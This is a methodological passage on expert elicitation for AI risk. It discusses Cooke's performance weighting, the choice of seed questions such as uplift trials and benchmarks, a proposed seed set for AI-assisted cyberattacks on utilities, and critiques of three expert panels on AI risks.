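Equal weights would be the natural choice if experts differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis, and they tested it by shuffling answers within each panel. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among "scrambled" experts, using each answer once. If the hypothesis is true, the scrambled panel's scores should look much like the real panel's.

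If one expert is much better calibrated than the others, shuffling the panel's answers spreads her good ones among the scrambled experts, so none of them is likely to score as well as she did and the panel's average score tends to fall. Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. For 20 panels, the real average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. A test that combined all 49 gave a p-value of about three in a trillion.

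This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across the seeds they answer. It does not show that ten seeds are enough to identify them, and some panels may contain no real differences. Cooke and colleagues estimate that rejecting the hypothesis for every panel would be wrong for about 22% of them. That figure is rough because they got it by adding p-values, and a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true.

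They also asked whether performance weights bring the median closer to the truth, which the scoring formula does not reward. The median of the performance-weighted mixture was closer to the truth than the simple average of the experts' medians in 37 of 49 panels. Cooke and colleagues describe it as 58% closer, but that figure comes from a ratio of distances of 1.58, so the errors were about 37% smaller.

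Much of this improvement can be had with equal weights. The median of an equally weighted mixture had errors about 22% smaller than the baseline, and performance weights reduced errors by only about 18% compared with that mixture. Cooke and colleagues seem to have calculated the 18% on the same seed questions used to set the weights, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

### The dispute over performance weights

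Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned the Delft results on two points, asking whether the weights encourage experts to be honest about each separate question and how the method performs on questions other than the seeds. Cooke's proof about averages does not resolve the first point. Cooke and Goossens reply to it that rules that score each question separately proved unsuitable for setting weights.

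Cooke (2008) reports that Clemen found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Clemen removed one seed question (a question with a known answer, used to score the experts) at a time, recomputed the weights, and scored the resulting mixture on the removed question.

Cooke objected that this procedure favours the wrong experts. For example, an expert whose 90% intervals miss four of ten true values, two on each side, has a calibration score of 0.10. If the analyst removes a question she missed, her score on the other nine rises to 0.27. Removing a question whose true value fell inside her interval lowers it to 0.06. The score she is given for a question she missed is therefore over four times the score she is given for one she didn't.

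Cooke correctly describes the effect within a single panel. But if the questions are independent, an expert's luck on nine of them does not predict her luck on the tenth, so across many panels the effect should not distort the average result for a single new question. It can still distort the calibration score, which depends on all the answers together. Clemen's test remains weak evidence against performance weights, even after Cooke's objection.

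Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also left out one question at a time and found that both kinds of mixture significantly outperformed the best single expert. This raises doubts about giving one expert all the weight, as Cooke's method often does. But Cooke and colleagues found that the method improved most on equal weights, with twice the combined score, where one expert had received all the weight.

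Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, questions Lin and Cheng's calculations. He compared the figures in an earlier paper of theirs with the published Delft results and found large differences. For a panel on space debris, they gave the performance-weighted mixture a combined score of 0.000006, while the Delft figure was 0.25. He could not identify six of their 28 panels. But he concedes that some of the Delft figures came from old software that handled very low scores poorly, so Lin and Cheng may not be responsible for all of the differences.

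Cooke likewise found errors in the code with which Flandoli and colleagues had tested four panels in 2011. He recalculated two of these panels with code checked against the standard software:

| Combined score on held-back seeds | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| First panel, Flandoli's code | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| First panel, checked code | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Vesuvius panel, Flandoli's code | 0.377 | 0.365 |
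| Vesuvius panel, checked code | 0.231 | 0.380 |

After the corrections, performance weights looked worse in both panels, and equal weights now clearly beat them in the Vesuvius panel. These tests trained on only about half the seeds, which puts performance weights at a greater disadvantage than training on 80% would, and two panels are too few to settle whether performance weighting helps. But the strongest evidence for performance weights comes from Cooke and his collaborators, so a large test by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

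Critics also worry that about ten seeds are too few to set weights. Economists who combine forecasts often find that a simple average does as well as weights estimated from past errors, because errors in estimating the weights can reduce accuracy by more than good weights would improve it. Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, since it is difficult to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke and colleagues can point to their scrambling test and their finding that the number of seeds had little effect on the cross-validated gain. This is a good answer to the claim that seed scores are just noise, but it is less reassuring to an assessor who has to defend one panel's weights, because the ice sheet panel's weights swung wildly with 16 seeds.

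The score used to compare the two methods is also open to question. In the classical model, the cut-off is set to maximise the combined score, and the model's supporters then use the same score to compare it with equal weights. The size of the advantage also depends on the background range. If performance weights and equal weights have the average calibration scores from cross-validation, 0.43 and 0.54, and information scores of 1.0 and 0.5, their combined scores are 0.43 and 0.27. If the background range were ten times as wide, both information scores would rise by about 2, and the combined scores would be almost level at roughly 1.3. One panel member with an enormous interval can widen the range that much, which could easily happen on questions about financial damage from AI.

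A high score doesn't show that the experts knew anything useful, either. In one Delft panel, option traders predicted the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. The performance-weighted and equally weighted mixtures both had excellent calibration scores of 0.95, but Cooke and Goossens found that the traders could not predict the price better than a simple historical average. Cooke and colleagues' result on medians partly answers the complaint about the scoring measure, because it uses a measure that the weights were not designed to maximise.

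Performance weighting takes extra work because the analyst must develop seed questions, which accounted for some of the one to three person-months that most of the Delft studies took. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights if the resulting mixture is acceptably calibrated. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the equal-weight mixture was acceptable in 38 of the 45 early panels, and the worst score in the 33 later panels was only just below the threshold. But an analyst needs seed questions to tell which mixtures are acceptable, so they are worth having even if she intends to use equal weights. Once she has them, she can report the results of both weightings with little extra work.

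The hardest objection to answer is still that performance on the seeds may not carry over to the targets. Cross-validation shows only that good performance carries over from some seeds to others, and seeds usually resemble each other more than they resemble the targets. Cooke and Goossens admit that if the differences between experts did not persist beyond the seeds, this would cast serious doubt on performance weights. They reply by asking whoever commissioned the study whether an expert who was confident and badly wrong on the seeds should have as much influence on the targets as one who was informative and well calibrated. Most people would say no, provided that the seeds are close enough to the targets for the comparison to be fair. If no such seeds can be found, Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to give up on rational consensus and pursue a more modest aim, such as surveying the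 range of experts' views.

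## Finding seed questions for AI risks

An analyst can score a panel on AI risks only if she finds seed questions that are close enough to the targets. On almost every study, Roger Cooke hears doubts about whether seeds can meet this requirement. In *Building on Foundations*, he replies that it is a "bald assumption" to say that performance on seeds cannot represent performance on targets, and that scientists should look at the evidence. His reply works well for office rents because the seeds and targets are the same kind of quantity. But a panel on AI risks may have to estimate what a future AI model will add to an attack that has never happened, so the analyst has to justify each seed separately.

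### What makes a good seed

A seed should come from the same field as the target and call for the same kind of reasoning. If the target is the success rate of cyber break-ins at utilities, a good seed might be how long utilities take to install security updates, because an expert answers both by thinking about how utilities protect their computers. The share price of a security company would be a poor seed, even though it also relates to cybersecurity.

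The experts must not know the answer to a seed question or be able to look it up. The analyst must learn the answer before the study ends, from a source she named in advance.

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field, even though general-knowledge questions from an almanac would be much easier to use. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs tested experienced and inexperienced experts on both kinds of question in 1988 and found that performance on almanac questions did not predict performance on questions from the experts' field. The two groups did about equally well on the almanac questions, but the experienced experts did much better on questions from their field, so an analyst using only almanac questions would have missed the difference that matters.

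This was a single experiment, and years of experience did not predict accuracy in the later study of the Great Barrier Reef. But the experiment gives analysts a good reason not to assume that skill in one subject carries over to another. This applies to superforecasters too, who earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics. If they join a panel on cyberattacks, they should answer the same seed questions as everyone else.

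### Why AI makes seeds scarce

Benchmark scores are attractive as seeds because they are exact and plentiful, but a question about last month's scores mainly tests who follows the news. AI companies usually announce a new model's scores on the day they release it, and specialists read them at once.

AI also changes quickly between the seed question and the target question. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran an eight-week trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). An expert who correctly judged how much one model helped novices may misjudge how much its successor would help them.

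Counts of past attacks are unreliable because many victims never report them. Jackson and colleagues add that estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. The analyst cannot score an expert's estimate of the number of attacks if nobody knows the true number.

Seed questions are hardest to find for catastrophes. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. They suggest checking parts of a risk model against experiments, since waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. An analyst can take the same approach with experts by using seed questions about single parameters, such as the chance of getting into a network, even if she cannot find any for the whole disaster.

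### Unpublished evaluation results

Experts can predict benchmark scores that nobody has measured yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares such forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI system reached 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is the hacking benchmark that SaferAI uses in its risk models, and it matters more to a cyber panel than the other benchmarks do.

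The OSWorld result also shows why the analyst should name the source and the date in advance. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% and later updated the figure to 72.6%. If an expert's 95% quantile was 70%, the first figure would fall below it and the second above it, so the expert's score would depend on which one the analyst used.

Forecasts like these can take a year to resolve, which is too slow for most panels. It is quicker to ask a company or government institute for unpublished results from tests it has run on a model. The analyst can then score the experts as soon as they answer, and could use the same results to test a language model as a forecaster. She has to ask every panel member who works for an AI company whether they have already seen the results.

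But a benchmark usually measures what an AI model can do on its own, while a risk assessor wants to know what people will do with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices who spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology tasks with the help of AI models. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. An expert might therefore predict benchmark scores well and still be poor at predicting uplift.

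### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures this directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results of a trial by Active Site, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time. The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

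The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%).

Before anyone knew these results, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The 30 superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and the 30 biosecurity experts were in between. The samples were small, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, but the three groups ranked in the same order in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the forecasts.

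These questions were about as good as seed questions for AI risks are likely to get. They concerned uplift itself, nobody could look up the answers, and FRI was able to tell the forecasters the results about three months later.

However, the result of a trial is partly luck. If 12% of all such novices would succeed with only the internet, a group of 76 would still produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. A forecaster who said 12% may therefore have been right about novices in general. Luck is unlikely to explain the error in the other forecast, because if the true rate with AI were 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. The analyst should ask the experts to forecast the percentage that the trial will report and remind them to widen their intervals to allow for chance.

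The wording of the outcome matters too. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An expert who expected AI to help a little would have looked right on some of these measures and wrong on others.

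The computer-based trial found substantial uplift, and novices with AI beat experts on several benchmarks. Hacking is mostly done at a computer, so this kind of trial is probably a better seed for a cyber panel than one that requires manual skill. Jackson and colleagues mention that AI developers and evaluators already run uplift studies with novice hackers.

Few analysts could commission a trial just to get seed questions for one panel. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. A cyber trial needs no laboratory and should be cheaper, but it is more practical to find a team that is already running a trial and question the panel before the team publishes its results. Collecting forecasts before publication can work on a large scale. *Forecasting Social Science* examines 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. Forecasters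 tended to overestimate the effects, as others did with AI's effects in the laboratory, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be large.

Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions about this one trial. Like the office rents, these questions are not independent of one another. An analyst would do better to take one or two questions from each of several trials.

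A trial may also underestimate what real attackers can do. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, although photographs might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. A criminal group with a year to practise may get more out of the same model. An expert can predict a trial's results well and still misjudge how much real attackers would differ from its participants.

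### Incident counts

Incident counts are plentiful and easy to score, but the analyst has to be careful about what they measure. Nobody will ever know the true number of ransomware attacks that hit hospitals next quarter, so she can ask instead how many a named regulator will list by a certain date. That question has a definite answer, but it tests what the experts know about reporting habits as well as attacks.

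Incident records often leave out AI's role, so a seed question about "AI-assisted attacks" would mostly test whether experts can guess how an investigator will label a case. Incident counts are better suited to seed questions about the parts of a risk model that don't depend on AI, such as how many victims ransomware groups claim in a typical quarter.

The analyst should also check whether an expert could answer the question by extrapolating from past figures. If a quarterly count has stayed between 190 and 210 for the last eight quarters, almost anyone can give a good interval for the next one, so a good answer is little evidence that the expert understands attackers.

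### Short-run forecasts and long-run risk

If suitable data do not exist, the analyst can ask experts to forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known. The largest test of this idea for extreme risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years and others were about 2100.

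By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

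Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

The experts did better on the AI benchmarks, while the superforecasters did better on the uplift trial, perhaps because superforecasters tend to expect less from AI. That would have helped them when the trial found little uplift and hurt them when benchmark scores rose quickly. An analyst who used only benchmark seeds would probably shift weight towards people who expect a lot from AI, and one who used only Active Site's trial would do the opposite. A panel on AI risks therefore needs both kinds of seed, because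 the choice of seeds may otherwise determine the panel's result.

FRI also checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concluded that short-run accuracy provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust.

This result shows that accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about long-run risk, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would not have moved the estimate much. It doesn't show whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, which nobody can test until the long-run questions resolve. The 38 questions also included topics such as the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air, and someone who knows about these may know little about AI. Scoring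 forecasters on the AI questions alone could have given a different result, because the experts did better on the AI benchmarks and also gave higher estimates of AI risk.

The uplift trial allowed a closer comparison. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters for the probability that, in 2028, a disease outbreak caused by humans would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. The middle half of the whole group's estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, while the middle half of the best 15's spanned a factor of about 70. When 65 forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved much closer together, but they had by then seen one another's forecasts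 as well as the results, so it is unclear how much of the convergence was due to the trial.

Even so, how well forecasters had predicted the trial was only weakly related to how likely they thought an epidemic was. The trial tested whether novices can complete laboratory tasks, which is only one step towards an epidemic. The forecasters may also have disagreed about how many people would want to cause one, how often laboratories have accidents and how well governments would respond, none of which the trial tested.

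For questions about the distant future, the tournament used reciprocal scoring as a substitute, rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Rose Hadshar notes in a post written with FRI that people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of extreme risk. But the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and many of them know one another. Reciprocal scoring may encourage careful thought, but it can't replace seed questions because it compares experts' answers with each other rather than with the facts.

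FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions specialists and superforecasters repeatedly about AI. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the questions have included near-term progress on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. The panel's record so far looks much like the tournament's. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

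Some questions on such a panel would not work as seeds. For example, *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Well-informed people could read the same novel and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

### What conditional questions add

A conditional question asks for the probability of an event if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute used such questions in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

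Splitting the question shows where experts disagree. Two experts may both say 0.3%, one because she doubts that AI will pass the test soon and the other because she thinks passing it would make little difference. The split also lets the analyst check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Suppose one person gives both median figures, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test. She can't consistently think that AI has more than a 20% chance of passing, because 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%.

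The condition can also serve as a seed question. Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This was a poor forecast about AI, but it is not evidence for or against the 1.5%.

Once a condition is met, the analyst should question the panel again instead of treating the conditional estimate, here 1.5%, as the experts' current one. When Parry and colleagues questioned forecasters some months after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%, for an event defined slightly more broadly. The sample was different, and some of the forecasters may not have known about o3. Others may have decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed to before a model passed it.

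Parry and colleagues also linked the risk to possible results of a future uplift trial. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks and only 5% of the internet group did, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed in such a repeat. Researchers could therefore use the result of a new trial both to score the 7% forecast and to see which conditional estimate applies.

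Conditional answers can also help to decide which short-run questions are worth asking. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them search for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Suppose an expert thinks a severe cyberattack has a 2% chance of happening, and that a trial has a 25% chance of finding a large uplift for hackers. If the trial finds one, she will raise her estimate to 5%, and otherwise she will lower it to 1%. Her estimate will change by 1.5 percentage points on average (25% × 3 + 75% × 1). If another question would move her estimate only to 2.2% or 1.8%, with equal chances, the average change is 0.2 points, so the question about the trial is better.

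### A seed set for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Suppose a panel has to estimate the risk that criminals with AI will break into utilities and cause long power cuts or large losses. The experts answer at the start of a quarter, and the analyst can wait until the end of it before she scores them. She could use these ten seeds:

| | Seed question | Where the answer comes from | Target it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
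| 1 | What share of a hidden set of hacking tasks does a named AI model solve? | An evaluator's unpublished test | How much of the technical work AI can do for an attacker |
| 2 | What share of novices with AI get into a practice network within two days? | An uplift trial that has not reported yet | Chance of getting in with AI |
| 3 | How many hours does AI save experienced testers on a standard break-in exercise? | A second, separate trial | Attempts per attacker per year |
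| 4 | What share of a company's staff will type their password into a fake page after an AI-written email? | The company's next security drill | Chance of tricking staff |
| 5 | What share of simulated break-ins at utilities did security teams notice within 24 hours? | Professional testers' unpublished reports | Chance of staying hidden |
| 6 | How many days did the median utility take to install a particular security update? | A regulator's unpublished survey | Chance that a known flaw still works |
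| 7 | How many flaws will the US cybersecurity agency CISA add this quarter to its list of those that attackers exploit? | CISA's public list | Supply of ways in |
| 8 | How many new victims will ransomware groups name on their websites this quarter? | A tracking service named in advance | Number of successful attacks |
| 9 | How many hours did the median utility need to restore power after last quarter's major equipment failures? | Utilities' unpublished reports | Length of a power cut |
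| 10 | What was the median payment on the ransomware claims that an insurer settled last quarter? | The insurer's records | Damage per success |

The first four items test judgment about AI. Forecasters have guessed too low on benchmark questions like item 1 and too high on a trial like item 2, so the set does not obviously favour enthusiasts or sceptics. Item 4 fills a gap in the method used by SaferAI, which had to infer a model's skill at deception from its skill at hacking.

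Items 7 and 8 have long public histories, so the analyst can include a simple rule as an extra member of the panel, with last quarter's figure as its median and limits based on how much the figure usually changes. If no expert beats the rule, she can't use these items to identify experts whose knowledge of attackers improves their forecasts. A single flaw in widely used software could also push both counts up in the same quarter, so she might replace one of them if she finds a better item.

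She will need partners for most of the others, and should secure them before she recruits the panel. A panelist who works for a partner could already know an answer. She can remove that question for everyone or exclude that person from the scoring, but should decide which before she sees any scores.

Some targets have no seed. Nothing in the table shows whether AI will lead more people to become attackers, which depends on their motives as much as on what AI can do. Item 9 covers ordinary equipment failures, but a utility might take much longer to recover from an attack if the intruder is still inside its network.

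An expert could also do well on the six ordinary security items and still misjudge AI. The analyst can look at the four AI items separately, but four is a very small sample. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 66% chance of getting all four true values inside her 90% intervals, and an overconfident expert whose intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time still has a 13% chance. Ten seeds are enough to expose gross overconfidence, but the analyst should add more AI items whenever she finds a suitable trial or evaluation.

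### What seeds cannot test

Even good seeds cannot confirm a very small probability. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p at the 95% level, the analyst needs enough cases without an event to bring this chance down to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True rate to rule out | Independent cases needed, with no event |
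|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A single event raises these numbers. With one event on record, the analyst needs 93 cases instead of 59 to rule out a rate of 5%.

If the true values for all ten seed questions fall inside an expert's 90% intervals, the same formula lets the analyst rule out only miss rates above about 26%.

Suppose a panel says that each utility has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a long power cut caused by hackers. With 300 utilities, an analyst would need 100 years to collect 30,000 cases, one per utility per year. The cases would not be independent, because many utilities use the same software and all of them face attackers with the same AI models. A new model that makes such attacks easy would endanger all 300 at once. Most of the cases would also involve AI models that attackers no longer use.

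An analyst can learn more by testing the steps of an attack. If an attack has four steps and attackers succeed at each 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If testers try each step 50 times and succeed five times, the 95% interval for each step's success rate is about 3.3% to 21.8%. The whole attack would succeed about once in 840,000 attempts if all four rates were at the bottom of this range, and about once in 440 if all four were at the top.

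With 500 attempts and 50 successes at each step, the corresponding figures are about one in 32,000 and one in 3,500. This is a large improvement, and running 2,000 attempts in total is far more practical than running 30,000 complete attacks. But multiplying the four rates assumes that the steps are independent, and testing each step alone cannot show whether an attacker who passes one is more likely to pass the next.

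## Expert panels that have estimated AI risks

Several groups have asked experts to estimate AI risks. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI questioned a small panel about ransomware. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Delphi study run from MIT and the University of Queensland. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports the results of its May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

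| | SaferAI | MIT and Queensland | FRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 9 cybersecurity experts | 272 AI risk specialists, of whom 214 finished | AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public |
| Question | How does AI change the parameters of one type of attack? | How severe will the harm from each of 24 risks be by late 2030? | Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity? |
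| Procedure | IDEA, two rounds | Delphi, three rounds | Survey with written reasons |
| Combined answer | Equally weighted mixture | Mean | Median |

None of the three studies reports using performance weights, so their estimates rest on the experts' reputations and reasoning rather than on their measured performance.

### SaferAI's ransomware panel

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. In an earlier study, the team had used the IDEA protocol to link one benchmark, Cybench, to one parameter. In the later study, the experts worked through a whole scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, for AI models at five levels of capability.

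The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step succeeds. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI model in the question became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers already pass a step 60% of the time, AI can raise that by two-thirds at most, but one expert could expect 10% more attackers and another ten times as many.

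Because the model multiplies its factors, disagreement about a quantity changes the total proportionally. Suppose two experts agree that each attacker group makes 50 attempts a year, that 6% succeed and that each success costs $500,000. If one expects 220 groups and the other expects 2,000, their estimates of annual damage are $330 million and $3 billion. Murray and colleagues suggest that analysts work on the quantities first, but the number of attackers is one of the hardest parameters to test with seed questions.

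The panel's distribution for total damage was so skewed that its mean lay above its 75th percentile. A few very high estimates can raise the mean this much. If eight experts expect $100 million of damage and the ninth expects $5 billion, the mean is $644 million, far from any of their estimates. A reader who sees only the mean would not know that it depends mostly on one expert.

In one of two odd answers, an expert gave a parameter a third of its baseline, the value the team had estimated for a world without useful AI. Murray and colleagues think this expert may have ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have thought it was wrong. Suppose the baseline is 200 criminal groups and an expert answers 67, because she thinks there are really only 50 groups and AI would attract another 17. She expects AI to increase the number of attackers by a third, but her answer enters the model as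 a fall of two-thirds. An analyst can avoid this by asking each expert for her own baseline, or by showing her the uplift that her answer implies.

The other odd answers came from an expert who gave the same value for a parameter at all five levels of AI capability. This would be reasonable if the expert thought the parameter doesn't depend on AI, but someone tired of giving 50 estimates might do the same. Only the expert's written reasons can show which explanation is right.

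The baselines themselves had passed expert review. The team tested that process by falsifying three values, and the one reviewer in the test caught all three, but his answers may show some anchoring. The team had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. The false number may have pulled his estimate upwards, or he may equally have believed 60% all along. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model could bias them towards it, and suggest having several experts build models independently.

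Without seed questions, the team looked for another sign of whether experts knew the limits of their knowledge. It measured whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where her best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Murray and colleagues argue that someone with the same information as her peers should be less confident when she disagrees with them. That is sensible if the information is the same, but a specialist who has negotiated with ransomware gangs may have good reason to be both confident and far from the average, and this measure would count against her. It also cannot detect an error that the whole panel shares.

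The panel assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The panel covered only one of their nine scenarios, and simulated experts supplied the AI estimates for the other eight. The finding that current AI increases the risk in seven of the nine scenarios is therefore not the conclusion of a human expert panel.

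The human panel's results show only that its nine members expected damage from this type of attack to rise as AI improves, and that they disagreed most about how many attacks there would be and how much each would cost. This is useful for deciding what to measure next, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether to release an AI model.

### The MIT and Queensland Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues had the broader aim of comparing 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They recruited people with at least two years' relevant work experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some were directly invited or nominated, and others volunteered. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

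Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves experts on, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario and once for a scenario in which companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In later rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers and one another's anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

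Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts may have had very different precautions in mind, since the survey left these vague by design.

Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Their 95% confidence intervals, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, indicate how much the mean might change if the team recruited another panel of the same kind. If such experts tend to overestimate the risk, recruiting ten times as many would narrow the interval without correcting the overestimate.

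Very different panels can produce a mean of about 20%. Every expert might give 20%, or four-fifths might give 5% and the rest 80%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. Readers can check this in the team's published data.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The larger problem is the definition. The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas. These levels included:

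- more than 1 million deaths
- financial losses of $100 billion or more
- the collapse of infrastructure across a continent
- a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy
- global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in.

Two experts who both say 20% may therefore be predicting different events, one a pandemic and the other a wave of fraud. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They needed a common scale to compare such different risks, and tested theirs on six experts beforehand. The test led them to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. But they left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of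 $50 billion had no level to choose.

It is also unclear whether the losses have to come from one event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion. Many of those crimes did not involve AI, but an expert who adds up all AI-assisted fraud over five years could reach $100 billion without imagining any disaster. The comments suggest that some experts did add up losses over time. One based an estimate for discrimination on losses of over $2 billion a year in areas such as recruitment and insurance.

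Another participant asked whether to count all the harm done with AI or only the increase over a world without it. Their example was a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that fewer of them receive transplants. If doctors would otherwise use a test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover, the formula's net harm could be much smaller than the number of deaths linked to it. By the clarity test, the question was not yet ready for an expert to answer.

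Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability of catastrophe from the 18 separate probabilities, because they did not ask about it and the risks are probably correlated. With a 10% chance of catastrophe from each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 categories described the same events. Some categories overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

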